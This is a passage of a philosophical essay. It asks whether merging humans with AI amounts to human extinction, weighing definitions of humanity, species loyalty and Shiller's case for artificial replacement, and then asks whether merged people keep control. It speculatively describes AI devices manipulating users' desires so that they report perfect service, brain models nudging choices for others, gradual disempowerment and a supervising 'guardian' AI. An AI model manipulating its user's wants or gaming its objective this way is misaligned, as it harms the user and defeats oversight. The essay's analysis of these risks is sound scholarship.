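Unlike Ord's definition of humanity, Bostrom's wording includes a machine that is brilliant but indifferent to right and wrong. Strangely, this means that if such a machine killed everyone, humanity would have survived. Bostrom would presumably still call this a catastrophe, since he says the same of a future in which a few humans barely survive in misery. He evidently wants to preserve something narrower than what he calls humanity.

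Finneron-Burns, by contrast, defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. On her definition, humanity ends in all three of her cases. It would also end if everyone uploaded their minds to computers, even if the uploads composed, joked and did physics as well as we do. She concludes that intelligent life without humans would be no better than human extinction.

Each of these definitions rests on a view of what is worth keeping. Bostrom cares most about what intelligent life could become, Ord about the capacity to do what is right, and Finneron-Burns about our own kind being the ones who achieve these things. Finneron-Burns says that what we take humanity to mean depends on what we value about humans. People who agree about every fact of a posthuman future can therefore still disagree about whether humanity survived.

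Finneron-Burns's own definition is hardest to accept in the case of Hell on Earth. It implies that if a tyrant made everyone miserable, humanity would be extinct even with eight billion people alive, and that humanity would come back if they overthrew the tyrant. It seems more natural to say that humanity had survived but its life had become terrible. Flourishing would then be part of what makes humanity valuable rather than part of what humanity is. Finneron-Burns raises this possibility in discussing Frick, but she still includes flourishing in her definition.

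Her inclusion of bodies matters more for merging, and it counts against uploads more than implants. Noland Arbaugh has a human body, a mind and a culture, and his implant threatens none of them. The same could be true of someone with an implant a thousand times better.

### Loyalty to our own kind

Finneron-Burns accepts that anyone who includes human bodies in the definition must explain why bodies matter. She draws on the British philosopher Bernard Williams, who thought that people need no excuse for caring specially about human beings.

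Williams (2006) begins *The Human Prejudice* by denying that the universe has a point of view. Many people used to believe that God or the cosmos took a special interest in us. Without that belief, he argues, things are important only to someone, not in the abstract. Human beings are important to human beings, and when we put other people before animals, we need not be claiming more than that.

Critics such as Peter Singer call this attitude "speciesism" and compare it to racism. "Because he's white" is no reason for giving a man a job, and "because she's human" looks like the same kind of reason. Williams replies that racists who had to justify themselves made false claims about other people's intelligence or morals, whereas someone who hears that there are human beings in a burning building needs no further reason to help. He admits that the attitude could still be a prejudice despite this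 difference.

He then asks the critics for their reasons. Singer would judge each creature by traits such as self-awareness and rationality. If those traits matter because we value them, we also value being human, so the critic's view is no better justified than anyone else's. If they matter because the universe is better for containing them, the critic is again relying on the cosmic point of view.

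Some utilitarians try to avoid this by imagining an ideal observer who takes on everyone's suffering equally. Williams answers that anyone who really took on all that suffering, even for a few seconds, would want to destroy the planet. Singer and the Oxford philosopher Julian Savulescu object that such an observer would also take on all the happiness. In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) defends Williams by doubting that the happiness would be much consolation. Nobody can know whether it would be, and Williams's case doesn't depend on it. His simpler point is that people use human standards when they rank humans against their possible successors.

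Williams's last example is the closest to a posthuman future. Benevolent aliens arrive with long experience of running peaceful societies. They have found that too much attachment to one's own species causes trouble, so they offer to rid us, painlessly, of our prejudices and some of our culture. Perhaps they conclude that things here will never improve until we are gone. A person who follows only principles that any rational being could share might have to help the aliens. Williams thinks the only question left is "Which side are you on?" He thinks loyalty to one's species is an ethical idea we already have, although we rarely need to spell it out because no other creature can argue with us.

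Grau quotes Singer's answer that he is on the side "that does what is right". Singer thinks it far-fetched that a fair-minded and far-sighted judge would ever see removing humanity as the only way to avoid much greater misery, but if that were the case, he thinks we should overcome our tribal instincts and accept it. Grau admires Singer's candour and suspects that the two camps will never agree, since each finds the other's conclusion absurd.

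Superintelligent machines could easily be like Williams's aliens, but merged people would be much less like them, because they would be our sisters and colleagues. Williams notes that human groups can blend by having children together, which humans and aliens can't do, and someone with an implant could have children with someone without one. Loyalty to human beings might be a reason both to resist a takeover by machines and to stand by a brother who had merged with one.

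Savulescu also objects that a species is an arbitrary group, because membership in *Homo sapiens* depends on the ability to interbreed or a certain set of chromosomes, and neither has any moral importance. He imagines us discovering that half of the people around us are made of silicon rather than carbon, and expects that we wouldn't much mind. Grau agrees that we wouldn't, but replies that Williams is relying on the everyday idea of a human being, which is older than any biological theory and would include our silicon neighbours. Patrone's *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’* (2013) also defends Williams against Savulescu.

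Grau's reply makes Williams's view harder to refute but less useful to opponents of merging. If neighbours made of silicon are human in the everyday sense, it isn't obvious why an uploaded neighbour could not be. Finneron-Burns might answer that the silicon neighbours have faces and bodies and grew up down the road, while an upload is a program in a data centre. That difference is real, but it gives Finneron-Burns no grounds for excluding someone who replaced her neurons with chips and kept her body and social life.

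### The case for stepping aside

Some philosophers accept that posthumans would replace us and think we should let them. Shiller's 2017 paper, *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, gives the most careful argument for this. Shiller assumes that we will be able to create artificial minds with every morally important feature of our own, including consciousness, love and artistic insight. He also assumes that we can do so without passing on our cruelty, arbitrary biases and tendency to deteriorate with age.

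Shiller begins his argument with a judgment most people accept, that it would be wrong to get rich by ruining the climate. This is so even though a different energy policy would lead different people to meet and have different children, so that those who suffered would owe their existence to our choice. We therefore have reason not to choose a much worse future for a small gain, whoever ends up living in it. He sees no good reason to deny the corresponding claim about benefits, which he calls the Future Beneficence Principle: if a fairly small sacrifice would make later generations much better off, we should make it, even if that changes who they are.

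Human lives are far from the best possible, and land, energy and materials are limited. If artificial creatures could live much better on the same resources, it then follows that we should spend the resources on them and let the human race end.

Shiller rules out force and suicide as means of replacing humanity. He proposes that people have artificial children instead of biological ones, or that each generation be much smaller than the one before. He says that stepping aside would be the "good and decent" thing to do, but he doesn't say that humanity would do wrong by carrying on, or that anyone should stop people from having babies.

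Shiller considers the objection that we could improve ourselves instead, which is roughly what Altman and Musk propose. He replies that our bodies were not designed for easy repair, so it will probably be simpler to build good lives from scratch than to remove the faults from existing ones. Humans also need food and a great deal of space. This reply weakens the argument that people should merge with AI because posthumans would have better lives. On Shiller's assumptions, creating machines with no human part would produce those better lives with less effort and fewer resources.

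Another objection is that struggle and imperfection give life some of its depth. Shiller agrees, but points out that designers could give artificial creatures whatever imperfections were good for them. Humans are unlikely to have ended up by luck with exactly the right amount of misery, and parents don't teach their children to mismanage money so that they will value solvency more later. For people who value the variety that humans add to the world, he suggests preserving a small number of human communities, though this is unlikely to satisfy them.

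Shiller's argument is vulnerable at its first assumption, because he concedes that it is very reasonable to doubt whether we could ever know that artificial minds were conscious. If we stepped aside for machines that weren't conscious, the result would be Torres's world without experience, with nobody left to notice or undo the mistake. Shiller presents his reason for stepping aside as only moderately strong, which isn't enough to justify that risk.

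Shiller's principle also applies only when we would lose comparatively little. Many people want there to be grandchildren, and people to read the books they love. Taking that hope away would leave them worse off even if nobody physically harmed them. Shiller expects the last humans to have the company of their artificial progeny, and he compares attachment to our species with bias in favour of one's own race or sex. But Williams argued against that comparison, and losing this hope would still be a loss to the people who hold it, even if it rests on loyalty to their species.

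The philosopher G. A. Cohen offers a different way to resist. *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2016) explains his defence of a bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist. If we could build a finer Great Pyramid, but only on the site of the old one, Cohen thinks we would have reason to keep the old one. We may also value things for their history with us, as a family keeps a battered dining table because of the conversations they had around it. Cohen applied both ideas to human beings, whom we have reason to preserve because they are valuable and because "they are us".

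This argument is quite effective against Shiller, since it explains why someone might refuse a better world without claiming that humans are the best creatures possible. It is not decisive, because Cohen allowed that a large enough gain could outweigh the bias, and the gain Shiller describes is supposed to be very large. The bias might also be just a reluctance to change.

Pugh and his co-authors think Cohen's and Williams's views imply little about enhancement. Most enhancers want to improve human nature rather than replace it, and wanting to improve what one is doesn't show hatred of it. A longer life, for example, might preserve exactly what Cohen wanted to keep. They conclude that even a defensible partiality for humanity could at most set limits on enhancement. For merging with AI, the limit would presumably fall where improvement becomes replacement, which brings back the problem of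 telling the two apart.

### Is Altman's successful merge an extinction?

Sam Altman's 2017 blog post contrasts a successful merge with a future in which humanity fades away. Torres replies that both outcomes are extinction, and in Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* sums up Altman's position as the view that "the only way for humanity to avoid extinction is to go extinct".

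The charge rests on an inference about what Altman means. He wants humans and superintelligent AI to form one team. The AI can't become a biological human, so humans must become digital beings like the AI. Digital beings are not *Homo sapiens*, so a merge that included everyone would leave no *Homo sapiens*.

Torres has some evidence that Altman thinks this way. In 2016, Altman told The New Yorker that the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge was uploading our brains to the cloud, and that he would love it. In 2018, he signed up with Nectome, a start-up that hoped to preserve brains for uploading later. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, adds reasons for calling uploaded people a new species: they would have no bodies, would not age, and could share memories until the boundaries between individuals disappeared.

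But a team can include more than one species, as a shepherd and a dog do. Altman's post also allows for electrodes in the brain, a possibility Torres passes over quickly before turning to uploading. Altman later said he would count it as winning if people "crazy uplevel". Torres reads this as a wish for disembodied minds, but the phrase is too vague to support that reading. Nothing that Merge Labs has announced would remove anyone from the species. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* distinguishes people like the investor Peter Thiel, who wants to keep a biological body in radically altered form, from people who want to do away with biology altogether. Given that distinction, Torres's charge of extinction is right about a world in which everyone has uploaded, if extinction means the end of *Homo sapiens*, but it doesn't apply to implants.

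In May 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to elevate people, "not entities to replace them". Torres finds this hard to reconcile with the earlier statements. Altman could answer that a merged person has not been replaced. To defend that answer, he needs a definition of humanity wide enough to include merged people and narrow enough to exclude machines that merely outlived us. Bostrom's definition is too wide, because an AI that carried on without us would still be intelligent life from Earth and so would count as humanity. Humanity would then survive whether the merge succeeded or failed, and Altman's contrast between merging and fading away would disappear.

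Torres's charge against universal uploading needs a narrow definition of humanity, either the biological one or Finneron-Burns's. Under the biological definition, the charge is correct but may not be a strong objection. If everyone had uploaded willingly and truly survived, Torres would have to explain why the absence of *Homo sapiens* was so bad, probably by appealing to something like Williams's loyalty. Torres's other complaints don't depend on a definition. Torres says that most people would refuse to become software, and that the billionaires who owned the computers would have little reason to let the poor in. If so, the idea of "one team" is unrealistic.

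### Tests of continuity

People on both sides run together several things that could continue or fail to continue. It helps to test for them separately.

One test of whether humanity has been replaced is whether the same individuals survive. If everyone now alive lived on in a posthuman society, it would be odd to say that other beings had taken their place. But their survival can't be required for humanity to continue, because humanity can pass from one generation to the next without any individual surviving.

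Descent links ordinary generations. It need not be genetic, since adopted children carry on a family. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, extends the idea to robots and other constructed beings, and argues that creating them could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after our deaths. But if making something is enough for descent, an AI that murdered us would also be our descendant, so descent alone can't show that humanity has continued.

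The *continuity of values and culture* allows for change. A medieval monk would reject most of what we believe, but an unbroken series of people who taught, argued and rebelled connects him to us. Frick's generations, who know nothing of one another, lack that connection. But an AI that had learned from all our books would inherit much of our culture even if every human had died, so culture alone is not enough for humanity to continue either.

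Checking whether *biological humans remain* is easier, but it can mislead. They would remain in the few human communities Shiller describes, even though nearly everyone else had gone. And if every adult had an implant, almost no one would be a biological human in the sense of a person without a connected AI, but there would be as many *Homo sapiens* as before.

*Consent* belongs on the list since part of people's objection to being replaced is that others impose it on them. But consent affects whether a change is fair, not whether it is a replacement. Even if everyone freely chose Shiller's proposal, machines would still replace humanity.

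A workable rule requires two of these links for a gradual transition. The later beings must be the earlier people themselves or beings those people brought up, and they must have taken on the earlier community's values and culture by living in it. They may later reject much of what they received, as children do. If either link is missing, the change is a replacement. This rule gives Altman the definition he needs, neither too broad nor too narrow, because it includes merged people who keep their lives and relationships and excludes an AI that has only read about them.

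People can disagree about how the rule applies to machines. Shiller's artificial progeny might grow up among the last humans, who might love them and teach them songs. Whether someone counts this as a transition will depend on whether they think a robot can have a childhood or only imitate one. The rule makes that the question to debate, which is better than arguing about the word "humanity".

### Four futures

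The table applies the tests to four futures. In the first, everyone alive now adds AI to their brain over several decades and becomes posthuman. In the second, parents edit their children's genes so heavily that the children form a new species, and the last unedited generation dies of old age. In the third, some people merge with AI and rule those who don't. In the fourth, everyone's AI takes over more and more of their thinking until the brain does little except keep the body alive.

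| Test or definition | The same people change | Modified children succeed us | Two populations, one of which rules | The brain falls idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the same individuals survive? | Yes, if they survive the upgrades | No, but no generation does | Yes, in both populations | Doubtful |
| Are the later beings our descendants? | They are the same people | Yes | Yes, in both populations | The bodies are, but the AI is something we made |
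| Did people consent? | Perhaps, to one upgrade at a time | The parents did, but the children couldn't | The rulers did, but the ruled may not have | Perhaps to each step, but not to the result |
| Do values and culture continue? | Probably, with changes | Yes, if the parents bring the children up | Yes, perhaps in two versions | Only if the AI acts on the person's values |
| Do biological humans remain? | Only children too young for implants | No | Yes | Hardly any, though human bodies do |
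| Is it terminal extinction (Torres)? | No | Yes | No | No, while the bodies go on reproducing |
| Does humanity continue (Bostrom)? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does humanity continue (Ord)? | Yes | Yes, if they respond to moral reasons | Yes | Yes, if the AI responds to moral reasons |
| Does humanity continue (Finneron-Burns)? | Yes, if they flourish | Only if their bodies count as human | Yes, if enough people flourish | No |
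| Is it a gradual transition on the combined rule? | Yes | Yes, if the parents bring them up | Yes, for humanity as a whole | No, unless the AI is part of the person |

When existing people themselves change, almost no biological humans remain, but nobody has died and the species is intact. Someone might still regret the change, as Cohen would, but it is hard to describe it as one set of beings pushing out another.

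Torres would call the arrival of the modified children terminal extinction once the older generation had died, and by the combined rule it is also a gradual transition. Both can be true, just as a language can end for good when its last speakers die, even if their grandchildren still tell stories about them in another language. The verdict under the combined rule would change if a company raised the children in isolation, with no parents and no connection to the past, since they would then be closer to Frick's generations than to anyone's grandchildren. Finneron-Burns's definition doesn't settle the case, because she doesn't say how far a body can change and still be human. She discusses our evolving into another species of *Homo*, and presumes that most scholars of existential risk would not regard that as the end of humanity.

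If merged and unmerged people coexist, humanity has not gone extinct under any of the definitions. Torres remarks that posthumans might keep the rest of us in pens like sheep, or in their homes like dogs. Humans kept this way would still survive as a species. An unmerged person could reasonably dread this future more than a peaceful extinction in the distant future, but she would be objecting to the power posthumans held over her and how they treated her, rather than to replacement.

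If the brain sits idle, the reverse happens. The species survives in large numbers, but if the reasoning now happens in machines that are not part of the people attached to them, those people have depended on technology until they lost their intelligence, which is the condition Finneron-Burns describes in the Stupid Virus. By Bostrom's definition, humanity still continues, because there is plenty of intelligent life. Whether the machine is part of the person matters more here than in any other future, because it determines whether a person has moved most of her thinking elsewhere or something else is steering her body.

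### Slow replacements and fast transitions

The pace of a change doesn't determine whether it is a transition or a replacement, and it is easy to construct examples of gradual replacement. Still, advocates of merging often take comfort in expecting it to be gradual.

If an update to implants that everyone already had gave them vastly better memories overnight, people would gain a posthuman capacity about as fast as any change can happen. They would still have the same marriages, jobs and grudges. The change would not replace anyone, because the individuals and their culture would continue.

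Shiller suggests that humanity could dwindle. If each generation were half the size of the one before, and machines that share no upbringing with humans filled the empty places, eight billion people would shrink to one in about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years. That is slower than most predictions about merging, and no one would live through anything like a disaster, but it is still a replacement, and Shiller calls it one.

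A slow change gives parents time to teach their children and gives people time to object, and perhaps to turn back. But it also makes people less likely to object, because each generation compares its situation with the one it was born into. After the human population had halved twenty times, a child would grow up among some 7,600 other people and a great many machines, and would think of that as the normal size of the human race.

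## Whether the human part of a merged person keeps control

The fourth premise of the argument for a posthuman future is that posthumans will hold most of the power. One objection is that an AI on its own would not be slowed down by a human brain, so companies and governments might prefer to use that even if some people merged deeply enough to become posthuman.

The Conversation published an early version of this objection. A brain connected to an AI might at first be useful for things machines do poorly, such as making decisions that depend on subtle context. But machines improve much faster than brains, so there might eventually be little reason to keep a person involved.

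### The cost of a slow step

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as the rest of the job allows. Suppose a share *b* of a job has to pass through a human brain, and AI does everything else *k* times faster than a person would. Then:

speed-up of the whole job = 1 ÷ (b + (1 − b) ÷ k)

The table applies this to a job that would take an unaided person 1,000 hours, with an AI that works 100 times faster.

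| Share that passes through the brain | Brain's hours | AI's hours | Total hours | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 9 | 109 | About 9 times |
| 10%, with an implant that halves the brain's time | 50 | 9 | 59 | About 17 times |
| 1% | 10 | 9.9 | 19.9 | About 50 times |
| None | 0 | 10 | 10 | 100 times |

In the first row, the AI is idle more than 90% of the time. A faster AI would save little time, because the human thinking alone takes 100 hours.

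The speedup in the second row would be a good reason to get an implant, but a person with the implant would still take almost six times as long as the AI alone. Assuming that the implant halves the brain's time is also optimistic if the delay comes from thinking rather than communicating, as the estimate that people act at about 10 bits per second suggests.

Competition therefore rewards taking humans out of decisions, and merged people would face that pressure too. A merged trader who approves every trade will lose to one who approves a strategy once a week, and both may lose to a fund that trades without human approval.

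This illustration uses invented numbers and assumes that the brain and the AI take turns, the job stays the same size, customers pay for speed, and the work is just as good without the person. In practice, one person might supervise fifty AIs at once, which raises the person's total output even if no single job finishes sooner. Things other than human thought also slow many jobs. If a drug trial takes three years, saving an hour of thinking makes little difference.

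The assumption about quality matters most. If the person catches mistakes that would ruin the job, a company that removes that person will only fail faster.

### What people add to a team with AI

Chess players have tested this the longest. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match in Spain against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with ordinary computers, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had machines. They were unusually good at deciding which program to consult about which position, and Kasparov concluded that working well with a computer could matter more than skill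 at chess.

People who favour partnership with AI repeated this story for years, but the advantage didn't last. The chess programs of 2005 had weaknesses, particularly in long-term planning, that a person could make up for. Later programs had far fewer, and a player who overrules one of the best today is usually making a mistake. Correspondence players are still allowed to consult engines for days over each move, but at the top level nearly all their games are draws, so it is hard to see what the people add. Chess is an easy case for machines, because the rules never change and everyone agrees on who won. But it shows that a person can be a valuable partner for some years and then stop being one without getting any worse.

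The meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combinations usually beat people alone, but on average they did somewhat worse than whichever of the two performed better alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations.

The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. In an experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. People who are worse than the AI at a task are presumably also worse at judging when to overrule it. The combinations did better at creating things, such as text, than at making decisions, though few of the experiments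 tested creative tasks.

Those experiments used older AI, but two later ones with chatbots fit the pattern. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Ethan Goh and colleagues, 2024) gave 50 doctors descriptions of difficult cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for doctors with their usual reference sources. GPT-4 scored about 92% when the researchers used it without a doctor. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Andrew Bean and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,298 members of the public what might be wrong with the patients in ten medical scenarios. The chatbots alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People consulting the same chatbots did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who looked for answers in their usual way.

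Advocates of merging could take some encouragement from the second experiment, because people often gave the chatbot incomplete descriptions and overlooked its good suggestions, and a closer connection might fix both problems. The person would then give better information about their symptoms but would be no better at judging what those symptoms mean. The doctors had a different problem. They often had the AI's answer on the screen in front of them, and sending it to their brains faster wouldn't have made them accept it.

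### The AI copilot

Unlike these experiments, a study by engineers at UCLA tested a brain-computer interface. It included an AI "copilot", which tries to work out what the user wants to do and helps them do it. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes four participants, three without motor impairments and one man paralysed from the waist down. They wore an EEG cap, and software turned its signals into movements of a cursor or a robotic arm.

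In the cursor task, participants had to reach eight targets and hold the cursor on each for half a second. The copilot improved the paralysed man's performance almost fourfold, according to Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*. In the arm task, participants had to move four blocks to four marked places on a table. The paralysed man finished in about six and a half minutes with the copilot and could not finish without it.

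The supplement to *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025) gives results for a simpler task with one block. The four participants together succeeded in 25 of 112 attempts without the copilot and 73 of 112 with it. The paralysed man went from 0 of 32 to 10 of 32. The gains are large for such a small group, but the engineers had also tried two other paralysed people whose brain signals were not clear enough to use.

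The copilot performed much of the task. A camera located the blocks, and the arm automatically picked up a block once it came within 2.54 centimetres. The user only had to steer the arm to the right block and then to the right place. Choosing one of four blocks takes two bits of information, and choosing one of four places takes two more. The man therefore contributed at most 16 bits of choice in six and a half minutes, equivalent to the results of 16 coin tosses.

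Even those choices came from the researchers, who told participants which block should go where. The researchers could have typed the list into the arm's computer, which would have finished sooner without the participants. But a paralysed man at home might want the glass rather than the book, and only he would know that. The human part would then provide the only reason for the movement, even though the computer would do almost all the work.

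The copilot could also misidentify what he wanted. In some early trials, the software chose a block based on how near each one was and the direction of movement, and once it picked up the wrong one. He could at least see this mistake happen on the table.

### Doing the work and setting the goals

People who delegate nearly everything can still be in charge. Someone who commissions a house can decide that it will have a music room without drawing the plans or laying the bricks. Delegating can even increase a person's control. Carle Illinois College of Medicine's *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis* (2025) quotes Lee, one of the copilot researchers, as saying that such a device could let users do daily tasks that now require constant help from caregivers. Users would regain control over when they eat, for example, even though the machine would handle most of each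 movement.

This is a good reply to the bottleneck argument. If a merged person spends one hour deciding what she wants from the 1,000-hour job and leaves the rest to the AI, the job takes 11 hours instead of 10. Few competitors could drive her out of business with a lead that small. The reply also fits Musk's suggestion that people will remain useful as a source of will.

But she can't make every choice at the start. The architect will find that the music room blocks the light from the kitchen, and he will either ask her what to do or decide himself. An AI that works 100 times faster than a person will reach such choices 100 times as often. If it asks her about all of them, she is the bottleneck again, and if it asks about none, it will decide much of what she gets. Checking its work afterwards takes her time too.

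*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that delegating to AI doesn't by itself mean losing power, since people may still have effective rights to decide, alternatives to the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. To keep control, a merged person would likewise need to be able to overrule her AI, replace it with another and change its instructions later. Someone with a new implant could probably do all of this. After twenty years, though, she might be unable to earn a living without it, or to follow its reasoning well enough to know when to object, and her right to switch it off would then give her little control.

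### A device that can change what its user wants

A device that writes to the brain might be able to change what a person wants without persuading them. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) examine this danger in "brain foundation models", large AI systems trained on recordings of brain activity. If connected to a brain-computer interface, such a system could learn to nudge people toward choices that benefit someone else, and do so in milliseconds, before they noticed anything.

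One concern about brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) is that users can't check what the device is doing. Someone who types the wrong word can see it on the screen, but a BCI may respond to signals its user doesn't know she is sending, such as the brain activity that prepares a movement before she is aware of intending it. A device trained with rewards for speed might start acting on that activity, making her arm reach for a glass before she had decided to pick it up.

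A merged person might not even object if her human part lost control. Bhattacharjee and colleagues mention "choice blindness", which Swedish psychologists demonstrated in 2005. The psychologists asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most people didn't notice, and many explained why they had preferred the face they had rejected.

Present devices are a long way from steering anyone's plans. Bhattacharjee and colleagues stress that these devices can't read arbitrary thoughts, and writing detailed information to the brain is harder still. But changing what someone wants may be easier than giving them information, because it takes less detail. In 2014 the Dutch researchers Mariska Mantione, Martijn Figee and Damiaan Denys described a man who received deep-brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder and became devoted to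 the music of Johnny Cash, which had never much interested him. When the stimulator's batteries ran down, he went back to his old favourites. He is only one patient, and nobody was trying to change his taste, but a few electrodes apparently did so without any AI.

This complicates Musk's view that the human part will supply the will. A crude device might be able to alter a person's wants more easily than any other part of her. If an AI's task is to satisfy its user, and it can also adjust what satisfies her, the simplest solution may be to make her want whatever is easy to provide, and she would then report that the AI served her perfectly.

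An implant could change what its user wants without giving the user anything to argue with. Friends, advertisements and coffee also change what people want, and a chatbot can persuade people without being connected to their brains. But people can argue with a friend or stop reading an advertisement.

### Ownership and the duty of loyalty

The person with the implant may not own the AI connected to it. The company that makes the AI could change it overnight with an update, raise the price or go bankrupt, as the maker of Rita Leggett's seizure device did. If a thousand merged executives relied on one company's AI, that company could influence all their firms at once. The real power might then lie with the people who approved the AI's updates, even if outsiders saw a society led by posthumans.

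Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose that AI linked to a brain should owe its user fiduciary duties. The law already imposes these duties on doctors, lawyers and others with power over people who can't easily check their work. The duty of loyalty would forbid a device from putting profit or anyone else's interests ahead of the user's. The duty of care would require thorough testing and monitoring, as well as support for the user's ability to make her own decisions. The duty of confidentiality would limit who could see her brain data.

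They want engineers to build these duties into the device and lawmakers to write them into law. A second AI, the "guardian model", would supervise the first. If the device detected the brain preparing to reach for a glass, the guardian would let the device become more sensitive, so that the arm responded promptly once the person decided to reach, but would not let the arm move before then. The guardian would also regularly check the device's inferences against what the user went on to do, and recalibrate the device if they stopped matching.

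This is better than relying on privacy law, because a device could keep its user's data secret and still manipulate her. It also doesn't require her to understand the software, just as a doctor owes patients care whether or not they understand pharmacology. But a patient can get a second opinion from an independent doctor, whereas the same company might well build both the device and its guardian. An outside body would have to test the two together, and again after every update.

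Loyalty also becomes hard to define once the device has changed its user. If a user like Ruth once loved composing and now finds it dull, a loyal device might protect her old ambition or respect her new boredom, and the duty of loyalty doesn't determine which. A guardian that waits for a conscious decision also brings back some of the delay that people have a competitive reason to remove. A trader whose implant didn't wait could move first. The duties would therefore have to bind every manufacturer, or the most careful ones would lose customers.

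### Institutions that no longer need people

Even if a device were perfectly loyal to its user, employers and governments could stop needing that person. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that institutions have served people tolerably well largely because they couldn't run without human help. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. But institutions also depend on human work and thought, which gives them a reason to look after people even without that pressure. A state that needs skilled workers, taxpayers and willing soldiers has good reason to build schools and listen to complaints.

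The economy depends on people as both workers and customers. In the United States, pay for labour comes to about 60% of national output, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. If AI did the work, workers would by default stop being paid, and they would then have less influence as customers too. This would not require any AI to plan a coup. Companies that insisted on close human oversight would lose to companies that didn't. People would stop training for jobs they expected to disappear, which would make them easier to replace. The companies that gained could use their wealth to influence the laws that might have restrained them.

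Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay prosperous, perhaps through investments or government payments, but have less and less say over what the economy is for. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and materials.

This reasoning is about people in general, but it also applies to merged people. A merged accountant might have an AI that does 99% of her work. If the AI would produce equally good accounts alone, her employer can rent it from the supplier and save her salary. Connecting the AI to her brain doesn't make her brain any more useful to the firm. She is safe only if she owns the AI, the law reserves the job for a person, or she contributes something the employer can't get elsewhere.

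Something similar could happen between her and her AI. At first it would have to ask what she wanted. Bhattacharjee and colleagues mention proposals for AI models that would behave as a particular person would, and her AI could use one to predict her answers instead. If it was right 99 times out of 100, asking her would begin to seem like a waste of time. But the one wrong prediction would often come when she would have changed her mind, which is when being in charge matters.

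This may not happen. Labour's share of American output has stayed near 60% for more than a century, despite extensive automation, because people moved into new kinds of work. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over particular tasks, while AI could take over nearly all mental work, including whatever people would have moved into, though this is still a prediction. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

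Pensioners are also a partial counterexample. Most no longer work and few could be soldiers, yet democratic governments court them because they vote. So people can keep influence after institutions stop needing their labour. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and no state has yet had to decide how to treat a population whose work it doesn't need at all. If merged people kept their votes and owned their AIs, they would be in a better position than Kulveit and colleagues fear, but because of legal and property rights that people can have without an implant.

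### What happened to the mitochondria

Phoenix's example of a successful merger, the origin of mitochondria, did go well if success means leaving descendants. Nearly every human cell contains mitochondria.

Mitochondria have kept little control. Their free-living ancestors probably had thousands of genes, but human mitochondria have 37, and only 13 of those code for proteins. A working mitochondrion uses more than a thousand proteins, so nearly all the instructions for building and running it are now in the cell's nucleus. Mitochondria can't live outside the cell, and the cell regulates their number and breaks down faulty ones.

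In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2026) draws a lesson that Phoenix leaves out, warning that nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees control to the partner that began the merger. Having made AI would not protect people. If selection came to act on people and their AIs as units, it would favour whatever arrangement worked best, and the AI might be better placed to coordinate the whole. Humans could then end up like the mitochondria, essential but subordinate.

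For that to happen, merged pairs would have to reproduce as pairs, because natural selection works on things that vary and pass their differences on. Implants aren't passed on this way, since children are born without them. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, suggests that a society could change that without altering anyone's genes by requiring every child to receive an AI device carrying a copy of what the parents' devices had learned. Families whose people and devices worked well together might then leave more descendants, and over the generations people and devices would come to depend more on each other. Rainey worries that a government or religious group could tamper with what the devices passed on.

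Human generations take decades, so evolution of this kind would be far too slow to settle who holds power this century, but businesses could evolve faster. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey imagines companies whose routines and knowledge are stored in an AI that others can copy into a new office, where it recruits staff. The companies that replicated best would spread, and they would tend to keep the employees who did as the AI directed.

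A human and an AI could become one evolutionary unit without becoming one mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what more they would need to think as one mind. Mitochondria and their host cells became a unit without any thinking, so Phoenix's comparison to them can't show that a merged person would be one person with a powerful new part rather than a component of something else.

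The comparison with mitochondria is partly unfair to people, who can foresee a bad bargain and pass laws against it. Mitochondria had no way to refuse the loss of their genes, and it was no misfortune to them because they never wanted anything. Many of the lost genes moved into the nucleus, where they still work. A merged person's values might similarly survive as a record in the AI after her brain had stopped taking part in decisions. It would be some comfort that the AI followed her wishes, but they would be the wishes she had when it made the record.

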